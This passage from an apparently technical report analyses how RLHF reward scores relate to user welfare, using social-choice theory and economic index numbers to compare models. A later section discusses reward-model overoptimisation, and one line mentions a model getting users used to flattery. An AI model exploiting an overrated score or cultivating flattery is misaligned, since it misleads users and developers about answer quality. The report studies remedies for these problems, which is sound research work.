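The first paper's lower bound for every method still holds, so a matched distribution doesn't ensure that the score follows average welfare. The two-group example has only answers A and B, which are equally common in the comparisons and in the reference policy. There is no mismatch, yet the score still favours the wrong answer. The exponential counterexample also remains valid, but it now seems to show a problem with mismatched data more than with RLHF itself. A lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

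How extreme it is in practice depends on the developer. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, the compared answers probably matched the reference model's fairly closely, because most came from similar supervised models. A developer who reuses those comparisons to train a much newer model, or who trains on a public dataset of other models' answers, could have a far larger $B$. Such reuse can also require the reward model to estimate scores for unfamiliar answers. The bounds leave out the resulting errors because Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time, with plenty of comparisons for every answer.

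### Welfare as a linear function of impact

Distortion measures the average loss but doesn't show who bears it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to calculate each user's gain or loss. They assume that a user's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the model repeatedly chooses between two answers. A model's *impact* is the vector

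$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\pi_z - \tfrac12\right)\right]$$

where $\alpha_z$ is the difference between the two answers' features in choice $z$, and $\pi_z$ is the probability that the model gives the first one. In words, the impact is how much more of each feature users get than if the model had flipped a coin. A user with weights $\theta_n$ then gains $\theta_n \cdot \psi$ in welfare.

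Suppose a model provides 0.3 more detail than a coin flip would and 0.1 less warmth. A user who values detail at 2 per unit and warmth at 1 gains $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. Another, who values detail at −1 and warmth at 4, loses 0.7. Their average change is −0.1, which also equals their average weights, 0.5 and 2.5, applied to the impact of 0.3 and −0.1. Maximising average welfare is therefore a linear problem once a developer knows everyone's weights. The team proves that the possible impacts form a convex set, and that every impact inside it corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's parameters within the space that the choices cover.

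The same mathematics gives a simple description of RLHF on pooled votes. If training and deployment involve the same mix of choices, the fitted model has the same impact as picking a random labeler for each request and giving the answer that this person would choose. In the two-group example, such a model would give B 53% of the time. Compared with a coin flip, average welfare would fall by about 0.04, whereas always giving A would raise it by 0.6. (This model simply reproduces the fitted probabilities. Training with a weak KL penalty would give B nearly every time and lower average welfare by 0.6.)

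When labelers choose with perfect consistency, the random-labeler rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. Gölz and colleagues found a limit on this loss only because they restricted how strong a preference could be. However, the rule gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. If a developer averaged people's stated weights instead, users could get more of what they want by exaggerating.

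Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their method to human choices about allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems and answers from language models. The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators, and the team reduced each answer to 15 features. They estimated each annotator's feature weights from that person's own choices, then calculated how everyone would fare under several ways of combining the weights. Both pooled RLHF and maximising average welfare left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would have. A rule that nobody may lose more than a set amount protected these annotators but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with those of many others.

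In the two-group example, such a rule gives up the whole 0.6 gain, because flipping a coin is the only way to make sure that neither group does worse than with a coin flip.

Across the four datasets, the random-labeler rule with perfectly consistent choices lost only a limited share of the best average welfare. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed in how much they cared. In the trolley and language-model data, they also disagreed about which features were good, but the worst case, in which a few people care strongly and an indifferent majority opposes them, didn't occur. These results are encouraging for average welfare, but they are calculated from fitted preferences, and nobody used the resulting models. People who chose more consistently also get stronger weights, so careless annotators count for less. If the 15 features omit something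 people care about, such as whether an answer is true, the calculated welfare omits it too.

### Fixed and varying objectives

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by the economist Joshua Gans, proves that RLHF raises welfare under two conditions. The score must equal the probability that an answer is acceptable, and welfare must never fall as that probability rises. Under these conditions, training can't lower the share of answers above any quality threshold, so it can't lower welfare, however weak the KL penalty. Disagreement can break the first condition, as in the two-group example, where the score ranks B above A although A is better on average.

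His other main theorem covers objectives that vary. Suppose an answer can be direct or careful, and users weigh helpfulness and caution differently.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Caution | Value at weights 80:20 | Value at weights 20:80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Careful | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Strong training on the 80:20 weights makes the model give the direct answer almost every time. If half the users have the 20:80 weights, average welfare is 0.55, whereas choosing the better answer for each user would give 0.80. Gans proves that strong enough training on one set of weights always gives lower average welfare than choosing the best answer for each user when some users in deployment have weights that favour a different answer.

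Whether RLHF leaves users worse off on average than before training depends on how many of them have the 20:80 weights. If the starting model gave each answer half the time, average welfare was 0.65 before training, so training reduced it in this case. If only 10% of users had those weights, training would have raised it from 0.70 to 0.72. Average welfare would stay the same if one user in six had them.

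Variation among users isn't enough to cause a fall, either. Because value is a weighted sum, the average value of an answer across users equals its value at their average weights. With the two kinds of user equally common, those weights are 50:50, and training on them would favour the careful answer and raise average welfare to 0.75. Average welfare fell to 0.55 because the weights used in training didn't match the average weights of the people who used the model. A developer could therefore cause such a fall by releasing the product to a different group of users, without changing the reward model.

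Getting closer to the ideal of 0.80 means giving different users different answers. In the two-group example, giving B only to the 60% who benefit would raise average welfare by 1.2 compared with always giving A. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF to tailor answers using information such as a user's settings or custom instructions. The method learns one policy that takes a user's groups into account, rather than a separate policy for each group, because a user may belong to several groups and ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations. As the data grow, the policy achieves a distortion of at most $D(\beta)$ within every group at once.

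Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure welfare. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF. Both figures are low, perhaps because few people strongly prefer one of the four coffees. The method also depends on group membership being informative about what people want. When it isn't, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\beta)$, the same limit as for a policy that treats everyone alike.

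## How can index numbers correct a comparison between an old model and a new one?

Users can value a feature differently in an old model's answers than in a new model's, even if they all agree about what they want. Two headings may help a reader navigate an answer, but a ninth adds little and may break up the argument. Suppose the new model writes many more headings than the old one. If a developer judges the new model using the value of one more heading in the old model's answers, the new model will look better than it is. If the developer uses the value of one more heading in the new model's answers, it will look worse than it is.

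Economists face the same difficulty when they compare what households bought in different years, because relative prices change between the years. They handle it with *index numbers*, which summarise many changes in price or quantity in one figure. Wang and colleagues borrowed the idea of a price in their work on reward models, but nobody appears to have used index numbers to compare reward scores or tested this use in an experiment. The proposal is derived from economic theory.

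### Two baskets and two answers

Suppose a household buys 10 bags of coffee and 10 boxes of tea, all at $2. A year later coffee costs $4 and tea still costs $2, and the household buys 4 bags and 16 boxes. A statistician can measure how much prices have risen by pricing the old basket in both years. It cost $40 and would now cost $60, a rise of 50%. If the statistician prices the new basket instead, it costs $48 and would have cost $40 a year earlier, a rise of 20%.

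The index that uses the old basket is the *Laspeyres index*, and the one that uses the new basket is the *Paasche index*. Both date from the 1870s. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, call them equally plausible, and recommend an even average for anyone who needs a single figure. The usual choice is the *Fisher index*, the square root of their product. With prices $p^0, p^1$ and quantities $q^0, q^1$ in the two years, the three are

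$$P_L = \frac{p^1 \cdot q^0}{p^0 \cdot q^0}, \qquad P_P = \frac{p^1 \cdot q^1}{p^0 \cdot q^1}, \qquad P_F = \sqrt{P_L P_P}$$

The Fisher index gives a rise of about 34% here. A simple average of 1.5 and 1.2 would give 35%, but the same method applied backwards in time multiplies prices by 0.75. Since 1.35 times 0.75 is slightly more than 1, prices seem to have risen even after returning to where they began. The Fisher index passes this *time reversal test* because its forward and backward results multiply to exactly 1.

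The statistician can also swap the roles of prices and quantities to measure how much the household is getting. At the old prices, the new basket is worth $40, the same as the old one. At the new prices, the new basket is worth $48 and the old one $60, so the household gets 20% less. This version can be applied to AI answers by replacing coffee and tea with the features of an answer, and prices with what one more unit of each feature is worth to the user.

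Keeping the old weights for convenience can seriously distort an index. *Substitution Bias and Fixed-Weight Price Indices in Time-Dependent Pricing Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen, 2026) compares fixed-weight inflation with true inflation in standard economic models. When inflation in these models jumped as much as it did in the United States after 2020, the differences were large and persistent.

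### Bounds on the change in welfare

For a given prompt, let $f^0$ and $f^1$ list the amounts of each feature in the old and new answers, and let $W(f)$ be the user's welfare. The marginal values $v^0$ and $v^1$ are the gradients of $W$ at $f^0$ and $f^1$, so each entry is the value of a little more of one feature. The *old-weight change* is $v^0 \cdot (f^1 - f^0)$ and the *new-weight change* is $v^1 \cdot (f^1 - f^0)$.

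Now suppose $W$ is *concave*, which means roughly that more of the same brings diminishing benefits. A concave function never rises above its tangents. The tangent at the old answer gives $W(f^1) \le W(f^0) + v^0 \cdot (f^1 - f^0)$, and the tangent at the new answer gives $W(f^0) \le W(f^1) - v^1 \cdot (f^1 - f^0)$. Rearranging both gives

$$v^1 \cdot (f^1 - f^0) \;\le\; W(f^1) - W(f^0) \;\le\; v^0 \cdot (f^1 - f^0)$$

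The true change is therefore at most the old-weight change and at least the new-weight change.

For example, suppose the two models' outputs differ only in the number of headings, $h$, and that $W = 4h - 0.5h^2$. The marginal value of a heading is then $4 - h$. The old model writes 2 headings and the new one writes 8.

| Weights | Value of one more heading | Estimated change from 6 extra headings |
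|---|---|---|
| Old | +2 | +12 |
| New | −4 | −24 |
| Average | −1 | −6 |

Welfare fell from 6 with two headings to 0 with eight, so the true change is −6, which the average gives exactly. This average is *Bennet's indicator*, which the statistician Bennet proposed in 1920. It is exact whenever $W$ is quadratic, because the marginal value then changes at a constant rate between the two answers, so its average between them equals the average of its values at the two ends. *Index Number Theory Using Differences Rather Than Ratios* (Diewert, 2005) describes the branch of index theory that grew from this indicator.

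The average can be badly wrong if welfare isn't quadratic, and nobody knows that it is. Suppose instead that $W = 4\ln h - h$, so that one more heading is worth $4/h - 1$. The old-weight change is +6, the new-weight change is −3 and their average is +1.5, but the true change is about −0.45. The true change still lies between the bounds, but the average has the wrong sign. A developer should therefore report the bounds with the average. If both bounds are positive, the new model is better, and if both are negative, it is worse. In each of these examples the bounds have opposite signs, so they don't show which model is better.

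The bounds are much tighter for small changes. In the quadratic example, they are 36 units apart when the model adds six headings and one unit apart when it adds one. Price statisticians see something similar when they compare countries. In *Reliability of Ideal Indexes*, Hajargasht (2022) derives a standard error for the Fisher index and remarks that people may reasonably trust a comparison of the United States with Germany more than one with Kenya.

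Some evidence suggests that such bounds are useful in practice. *The Empirical Welfare Content of International Price and Income Comparisons* (2025) finds that most existing indices largely stay within the limits set by economic theory. But those comparisons concern shoppers, who see the price of coffee and choose how much to buy. Under standard assumptions, relative prices then reflect relative marginal values, so statisticians can get the weights from prices with little extra work. AI users don't buy headings at a listed price, so researchers have to find the weights some other way.

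### Finding the weights

The most direct way is to test users on versions of an answer that differ by one heading, once with the old model's answers and once with the new model's.

The feature prices from the forecasting experiments are not a ready-made substitute for users' marginal values, because they come from a score. Wang and colleagues also measure them by deleting a whole feature, which gives an average value rather than a marginal one. In the quadratic example, deleting both headings from the old answer lowers welfare by 6 units, or 3 per heading, but the marginal value of a heading is only 2. Deleting all eight from the new answer leaves welfare unchanged, but the marginal value is −4. Putting the averages of 3 and 0 into Bennet's formula gives a change of +9, while the marginal values give −6.

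The totals are more useful. Headings contributed 6 to the old answer and nothing to the new one, so their contribution fell by 6, whatever the shape of $W$. This works when researchers can delete the feature cleanly. They still have to compare the two answers without headings, since the new model may also have changed the text under them.

Wang and colleagues found diminishing returns in their reward model, where one more formatting element added less than average to the score of an answer that already had a dozen. But diminishing returns in a score don't guarantee diminishing returns for users, and features can also interact. The table uses headers and lists from the same experiments to show how interactions affect the bounds. It gives the value, in standard deviations, of changing a plain answer to one with both features, and counts bold text together with headers.

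| | Old weights (add each feature alone) | New weights (remove each alone) | Average | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.768 | 0.202 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| Gold reward | 0.075 | 0.357 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

Headers and lists are substitutes in the proxy reward, and the old-weight change is larger than the new-weight change, as the theory for concave functions requires. In the gold reward, each feature is worth more when the other is present, and the old-weight change is the smaller of the two. The measured change is also larger than the old-weight change, which would be its upper bound if the reward were concave.

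The average is right in both rows because simple algebra guarantees it for any two features that are either present or absent, so these results don't show that the method works in general. The guarantee doesn't hold for three features. If an answer gains one unit of value only when all three are present, the old-weight change is 0, the new-weight change is 3, and their average of 1.5 is half a unit too high.

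### Zeros, units and anchor answers

Price indices are usually ratios, which makes sense because a price of zero means something. The zero of a reward score is arbitrary. A rise in the average score from 2 to 3 looks like an improvement of 50%, but if every score were 10 points higher, it would look like one of about 8%. The difference is 1 in both cases. This is the reason for using Bennet's differences in place of the Fisher ratio. (They also avoid the trouble with time reversal, since swapping the old and new models just changes the sign.)

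The difference between two values depends on their unit. Diewert and Fox (2017), in *The Difference Approach to Productivity Measurement and Exact Indicators*, point out this problem with money. A firm's value added is measured in dollars in both years, but a dollar may buy less in the later year, so they suggest correcting for inflation before subtracting. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can likewise agree on every ranking and still differ in their units.

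The simplest solution is to score both language models' answers with the same reward model. If a developer has only the old language model's scores from an old reward model and the new language model's scores from a newer one, both reward models need to score some shared *anchor answers*, like the common pool in the rent experiments by Wang and colleagues.

Suppose two anchors score 0 and 2 on the old reward model and 5 and 9 on the new one. Subtracting 5 from a new score and halving the result converts it to the old scale, so a new score of 11 converts to 3. A third anchor can test the conversion. If it scored 1 on the old reward model, it should score 7 on the new one. If it scores 8.5 instead, no straight-line conversion fits all three anchors, and the two models probably reward different things. Because every prompt can have its own offset, comparisons across prompts need anchors for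 each prompt or some other evidence about the offsets.

The choice of anchors can matter a great deal, as an index of AI prices shows. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how fast the price of a given level of AI capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. It measured capability using 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Ten anchor benchmarks, which had been run on both older and newer models, put them on the same scale. Six of these anchors worked differently for models released in different years, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training.

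Leaving out the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation between the two versions of the scale was 0.998). But the estimated price decline shrank from about 59% a year to 32% when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, and from 53% to 30% with a common correction for measurement error. With Zhu's preregistered method, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. The index multiplies the gain in capability by the estimated price difference between models one standard deviation apart in capability, and the new scale roughly halved that difference.

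Any index built on scores depends on the size of the gaps between scores, not only on their order. Suppose bad, fair and good answers score 1, 2 and 4. A new model's coding answers improve from bad to fair, but its answers to requests for advice slip from good to fair. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the new model is worse on average, because the gain of 1 is smaller than the loss of 2. If the three levels instead score 1, 3 and 4, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, so the same model is better. Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly may therefore not be enough to determine whether the new model is better.

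### When users ask for different things

A new model often attracts different requests, and this can hide an improvement. Suppose coding and advice are the only two kinds of request.

| Request | Old share | New share | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 20% | 6 | 7 |
| Advice | 50% | 80% | 3 | 3.5 |

The new model does better on both, yet its average score is 4.2, compared with 4.5 for the old one. Bennet's method separates the two causes. With $s_k$ as the share of requests of kind $k$ and $r_k$ as their average score, the change in the overall average is

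$$\sum_k \tfrac12 (s_k^0 + s_k^1)(r_k^1 - r_k^0) \;+\; \sum_k \tfrac12 (r_k^0 + r_k^1)(s_k^1 - s_k^0)$$

Diewert and Fox use a formula of this form to split a change in a firm's value added into changes in prices and changes in quantities. Here the first sum is the effect of better answers, $0.35 \times 1 + 0.65 \times 0.5 = +0.675$. The second is the effect of the change in mix, $-0.3 \times 6.5 + 0.3 \times 3.25 = -0.975$. They add up to the fall of 0.3.

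The effect of better answers uses only differences between scores for the same kind of request, so adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change it. The constant can change the effect of the mix, which uses the scores themselves. If the reward model added 4 to every advice score, the effect of better answers would still be +0.675, but the effect of the mix would become +0.225. The overall average would then rise by 0.9 instead of falling by 0.3, with the same answers and the same requests.

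Raw scores carry some information about differences between prompts, as the selection tests on HelpSteer showed, so the mix term isn't necessarily all noise. But even a reliable mix term would not show that anyone was worse off. People may ask for advice more often because the new model is good enough to be worth asking. They would then be better off, even though their requests lower the average score.

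Splitting requests into kinds works only if the requests within each kind stay similar. If users of the new model ask harder coding questions, the rise from 6 to 7 understates the improvement. Running both models on the same prompts avoids this problem. If the scores within each kind stay as in the table, the improvement is 0.75 with the old mix of requests and 0.60 with the new mix, which again average to 0.675.

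Benchmarks also have a mix of requests, which may differ from users' own mix. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) describes one way this difference can overstate a model's performance. "Jagged" means that an AI system can do well on one task and fail on another that looks almost the same. In his theory, tasks lie along a line, and the model has the right answers only at scattered points. It interpolates between those points, with an expected error proportional to the length of the gap.

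He compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone who walks across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. A benchmark that tests each gap equally often is like the engineer's average of 5, and users whose tasks fall evenly along the line experience 6.8. In general,

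$$\text{user error} = \text{benchmark error} \times (1 + \mathrm{CV}^2)$$

where CV, the *coefficient of variation*, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge it is $3/5$, which gives a factor of 1.36. If the known points are scattered purely at random, CV is 1 and users experience twice the benchmark error.

The correction leaves the percentage improvement unchanged when both models have the same CV, but it matters when the new model is more uneven than the old one. Suppose the benchmark error falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while CV rises from 0.5 to 1. The error users experience rises from 0.375 to 0.40, so the new model is slightly worse for them even though its benchmark error is one third lower.

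The formula comes from a theoretical model, and nobody can measure the gaps between what a real language model knows. A benchmark that already samples tasks in proportion to their use needs no correction, and applying one would count the weak areas twice. Developers with usage records can instead weight the scores by actual requests, but those records are biased because people stop bringing tasks that the model does badly. Gans shows that if users could see how reliable each answer was, they would benefit from a model even where relying on it blindly would harm them on average.

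### Comparing through checkpoints

Since the bounds are tighter for small changes, a developer who has saved several versions of a model can compare each version with the next and add up the results. Economists call this *chaining*. In the quadratic example, suppose the number of headings rises from 2 to 8 one at a time. The old-weight changes are then 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3, which add up to −3, and the new-weight changes add up to −9. The single comparison gave bounds of −24 and +12, which didn't settle whether the new model was better or worse. The chained bounds are both negative, so they show that the new model is worse, without assuming that $W$ is quadratic.

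Chaining also improves the average when $W$ isn't quadratic. In the logarithmic example, the single comparison gave +1.5, but the true value was −0.45. Adding checkpoints at four and six headings gives −0.17, which at least has the right sign.

Adding up old-weight changes over several updates can give a misleading total when features fluctuate instead of moving steadily in one direction. Suppose a model goes from 2 headings to 8 in one update and back to 2 in the next. In the quadratic example, the old-weight change is +12 for the first update and +24 for the second, a total gain of 36, even though users end up with the same answers they had at the start. Diewert and Shimizu call this *chain drift*, and it affects price indices when sales and seasons make prices and purchases fluctuate.

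Bennet's average gives −6 and then +6 here, so it doesn't drift, but it can on less simple routes. In the logarithmic example, if the number of headings goes from 2 to 8, then to 5 and back to 2, the three averages are +1.5, +1.05 and −1.2, which add up to +1.35 although nothing has changed in the end. The Fisher index has the same defect. Hajargasht notes that it isn't *transitive*, meaning that a comparison through a third country can disagree with the direct one.

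The World Bank's programme for comparing prices across countries handles this with the GEKS method, which averages the comparisons made through every available country. The same idea works with differences. To compare two checkpoints, a developer adds the change from the first to an intermediate checkpoint and the change from that checkpoint to the second. The developer then averages this total using every checkpoint as the intermediate one, including the two being compared. The table does this for the three versions in the logarithmic example.

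| Change in headings | Bennet | GEKS | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | +1.20 | +1.65 | +0.67 |
| 5 to 8 | −1.05 | −0.60 | −1.12 |
| 2 to 8 | +1.50 | +1.05 | −0.45 |

The GEKS figures are consistent, since the first two now add up to the third, but they aren't more accurate overall. GEKS reduced the largest error but made the two smaller comparisons worse, and the change from 2 to 8 still has the wrong sign. Adding a fourth checkpoint would also change all three figures, including any already published. Diewert and Shimizu discuss how to link new results to old ones, which they call the extension problem. For model comparisons, closely spaced checkpoints seem more valuable than a more sophisticated average of distant ones.

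### New features and changing tastes

Sometimes the new model gives users something the old one never did, such as charts. The old answers contain none, so they provide no old weight for charts. Price statisticians have the same problem with new products, which have no earlier price.

One method compares only what exists in both periods. In Zhu's figures, an index of this kind, which followed each AI model's own price, fell by only 7% a year because companies rarely changed the prices of existing models. Most of the improvement came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, and the index missed it because it left out each new model until its second month. An index of answers that left out charts would likewise miss any improvement that came from adding them.

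Zhu's estimate of 40% a year came from *hedonic* quality adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics. The method fits the equation

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

where $p$ is a model's price, $\theta$ its capability and $\delta_t$ a separate effect for each month. The month effects show how the price of a fixed level of capability changed, even if no single model was on sale throughout. For answers, researchers could describe a chart by qualities that old answers also have, such as how quickly readers find a figure and how well they remember it, and estimate the value of those qualities from both models' answers.

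If a model adds charts mainly to answers that would be good without them, this kind of regression will overstate the value of charts. Hedonic prices also describe a market, and Zhu says explicitly that the index doesn't measure the welfare buyers gained.

AI researchers can add a chart to an old answer and see whether it helps, whereas price statisticians can't go back and sell a product in a year before it existed. Suppose $c$ charts are worth $3c - 0.5c^2$, and the new model gives two charts where the old one gave none. The marginal value of charts is 3 per chart in the old answers and 1 in the new ones. Multiplying each value by the two added charts gives an old-weight change of +6 and a new-weight change of +2, and their average of +4 is the true gain. This wouldn't work for a wholly new ability, such as booking a trip instead of describing how to book one. Researchers would have to measure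 directly what that ability does for users.

Users' tastes can also change between the two releases. Suppose people come to value each heading 2 units less, perhaps because they now read on smaller screens. In the quadratic example, the new-weight change becomes −36, and its average with the old-weight change of +12 is −12. The true change from 2 to 8 headings is −6 by the old tastes and −18 by the new ones, so the average measures the change by tastes halfway between the two.

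Holding tastes fixed and reporting both figures makes the comparison clearer. This means asking today's users about the old answers as well as the new ones. If the new model changed what people want, for instance by getting them used to flattery, judging it by their new tastes would give it credit for that change.

If tastes are fixed and $W$ is concave, the new-weight change can't exceed the old-weight change, so if it does, at least one of those assumptions is false. *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) notes a similar regularity in price statistics, where the Paasche index is usually no higher than the Laspeyres index. It also describes tests of whether a series of purchases could all come from one fixed set of preferences. In the headings example, the new-weight change (−36) is below the old-weight change (+12)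 even though tastes changed, so finding the expected order is only weak evidence that tastes stayed the same.

### Comparing the models directly

When a direct trial of the two models is feasible, it is a better method than using index numbers. If both models still run, researchers can randomly assign them to users and measure the outcome, as in the Turkish mathematics trial. This gives the change in welfare without feature weights or assumptions about curvature. For a single pair of models, it will probably also cost less, because the index method already needs two experiments to find the marginal values for both models.

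A direct trial doesn't remove every problem that index numbers address. Someone still has to choose the requests, and in the coding and advice example the improvement is 0.75 or 0.60 depending on whether they come from the old model's users or the new one's. A trial that finds users worse off by 6 also doesn't show that headings were the cause, and the developer needs to know the cause to fix the next version. Direct trials become expensive when there are many versions, since 20 models form 190 pairs. Once a company retires a model and it no longer runs, researchers can reuse its saved answers but can't test it on today's requests.

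An index is therefore most useful for explaining the result of a direct trial or estimating changes between trials. A developer might run a trial on the first and last of ten checkpoints and use feature weights to estimate what happened at the eight in between. If the estimated changes from one checkpoint to the next don't add up to the trial result, the index is missing an important feature or its weights are wrong.

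When weights come from ratings, wrong weights are the more serious danger, because people sometimes give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. Suppose raters overvalue every heading by 3 units. In the quadratic example, one more heading then seems to be worth +5 in the old answers and −1 in the new ones. The measured change is +30 with the old weights and −6 with the new weights. The average is +12, although users are 6 units worse off.

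The average is still exact, but it measures what raters like rather than user welfare. Raters overvalue each heading by the same amount for both models, but this bias doesn't cancel because the new model has six more headings. Closer checkpoints, better anchors and a corrected mix of requests would only make the estimate of the +12 more precise. To correct the bias, developers would have to know that it was 3 units per heading, which they can't learn from the ratings alone.

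## Which changes to training keep the score closer to welfare?

Index corrections change how developers compare models, but training can still push a policy towards answers that the score overrates. To prevent this, developers can refit the reward model to the policy's current answers, or make the policy rely less on scores that may be wrong. The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | What changes | Fresh judgements needed | How researchers judged success |
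|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Old comparisons count for more if the current policy gives those answers more often | None | A reward model or a language model |
| Iterated RLHF | Raters compare the latest policy's answers, and training runs again | A new batch each round | A reward model |
| Regret-robust training | The policy hedges against plausible errors in the score | None in training, some to set the size of the hedge | A reward model |
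| Uncertainty penalties | An answer counts for less if reward models or raters disagree about it | None, or several ratings per answer | A reward model or simulated tasks |

All four target errors in the learned score, and none of them corrects raters who approve of answers that are bad for users.

### Reweighting old comparisons

A reward model with limited capacity can't fit every kind of answer equally well, so it fits the common kinds best. When the policy changes, different kinds become common. *Importance weighting* adjusts for this by giving each old comparison the weight

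$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1|x)\,\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy that wrote them and $\pi$ is the current one.

Suppose 80% of the old policy's answers were short and 20% were long, while 40% of the current policy's answers are short and 60% are long. Each short answer then multiplies the weight by 0.5, and each long answer multiplies it by 3.

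| Pair | Share of old comparisons | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 64% | 0.25 | 16% |
| One of each | 32% | 1.5 | 48% |
| Both long | 4% | 9 | 36% |

The weighted shares match the pairs that the current policy would write. Suppose a reward model can only learn to favour either more detail or less. Raters prefer more detail in 80% of the short pairs and less detail in 80% of the long pairs, and they split evenly on mixed pairs. Favouring detail agrees with 68% of the old votes but only 44% of the weighted ones, so the weights reverse what the model learns. A reward model that could learn to favour more detail in short pairs and less in long pairs wouldn't need the weights, given enough data.

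The weights make the estimate noisier. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the 40 between long answers now carry 36% of the total weight, so a few odd votes among them can change the result. The weighted data are roughly as informative as 250 unweighted comparisons. If the policy starts writing long answers 90% of the time, those 40 comparisons carry 81% of the weight, and the data are only as informative as about 60 unweighted comparisons.

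In general, $N$ weighted comparisons from the old policy are roughly as informative as $N/(1+\chi^2)^2$ comparisons from the current one, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the current policy from the old one. In the three-answer example, the divergence was 189 at $L = 3$. If every prompt were like that, 300,000 comparisons would be equivalent to about eight. Weighting also provides no information about a kind of answer that never appeared in the comparisons.

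The problem is worse for language models because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the current policy is 5% more likely to choose each of 100 tokens, the whole answer is about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 17,000.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build a training method around these weights. They point out that even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers can produce a reward model that is wrong for later policies. Their method has four steps:

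1. The starting policy writes pairs of answers, an evaluator picks the better one in each pair, and a reward model learns from these choices in the usual way.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on 100,000 of its own answers, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.
3. The developer calculates how likely the current policy is to write each of the original answers, then retrains the reward model on the original choices with the resulting weights.
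4. The current policy becomes the new reference for the KL penalty, and training continues for another 100,000 answers. Steps 3 and 4 can then repeat.

The method needs no new answers from the policy and no new labels. The researchers tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. They used an eight-billion-parameter reward model both to supply the labels and to judge how often the trained policies' answers beat the reference answers in each dataset. The table compares three stages of the corrected method with ordinary reinforcement learning and DPO.

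| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | DPO | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

The improvement on summaries is large and appears with every policy. The chatbot gains of about three points could be noise, since only the first row averages several runs, and its standard deviations are 1.7 to 2.7 points for the two reinforcement-learning methods. In another test, where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training data and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% with ordinary training to 70.4%.

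It is less clear that importance weighting caused these gains. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues raised every weight to the power of 0.001 in their main experiments. If the current policy is 22,000 times as likely as the starting policy to write a pair of answers, that pair counts for only 1% more than a pair both policies are equally likely to write. In the example above, weights of 0.25 and 9 would become 0.999 and 1.002. Real answers can have much more extreme ratios, so the weights probably had some effect, though a mild one.

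In single runs, moving the KL reference without reweighting anything raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for two stages of the full method and 71.7% for three. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the new reference, which lets the policy move further. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary training also helped, but less than the full method.

The clearest support for the weighting itself comes from a toy problem where the answers were points on a plane and the reward model was a tiny network with four hidden units. With the full weights used there, the retrained reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy got close to the best possible reward in three stages, while ordinary training stalled.

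To use the method, a developer needs to know how likely the model was to generate each of the compared answers. A company can easily get these probabilities for its own models, but usually can't get them for public comparisons of other companies' models.

### Asking raters again

Iterated RLHF collects new judgements after each round of training instead of reusing old ones. The latest policy writes new pairs of answers, raters compare them, and a new reward model is trained on their comparisons. Many developers work this way. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well iterated RLHF limits overoptimisation over four rounds.

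They trained a policy with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 million, and a seven-billion-parameter gold model took the place of the raters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. The researchers compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| Choice | Options compared | Most robust option |
|---|---|---|
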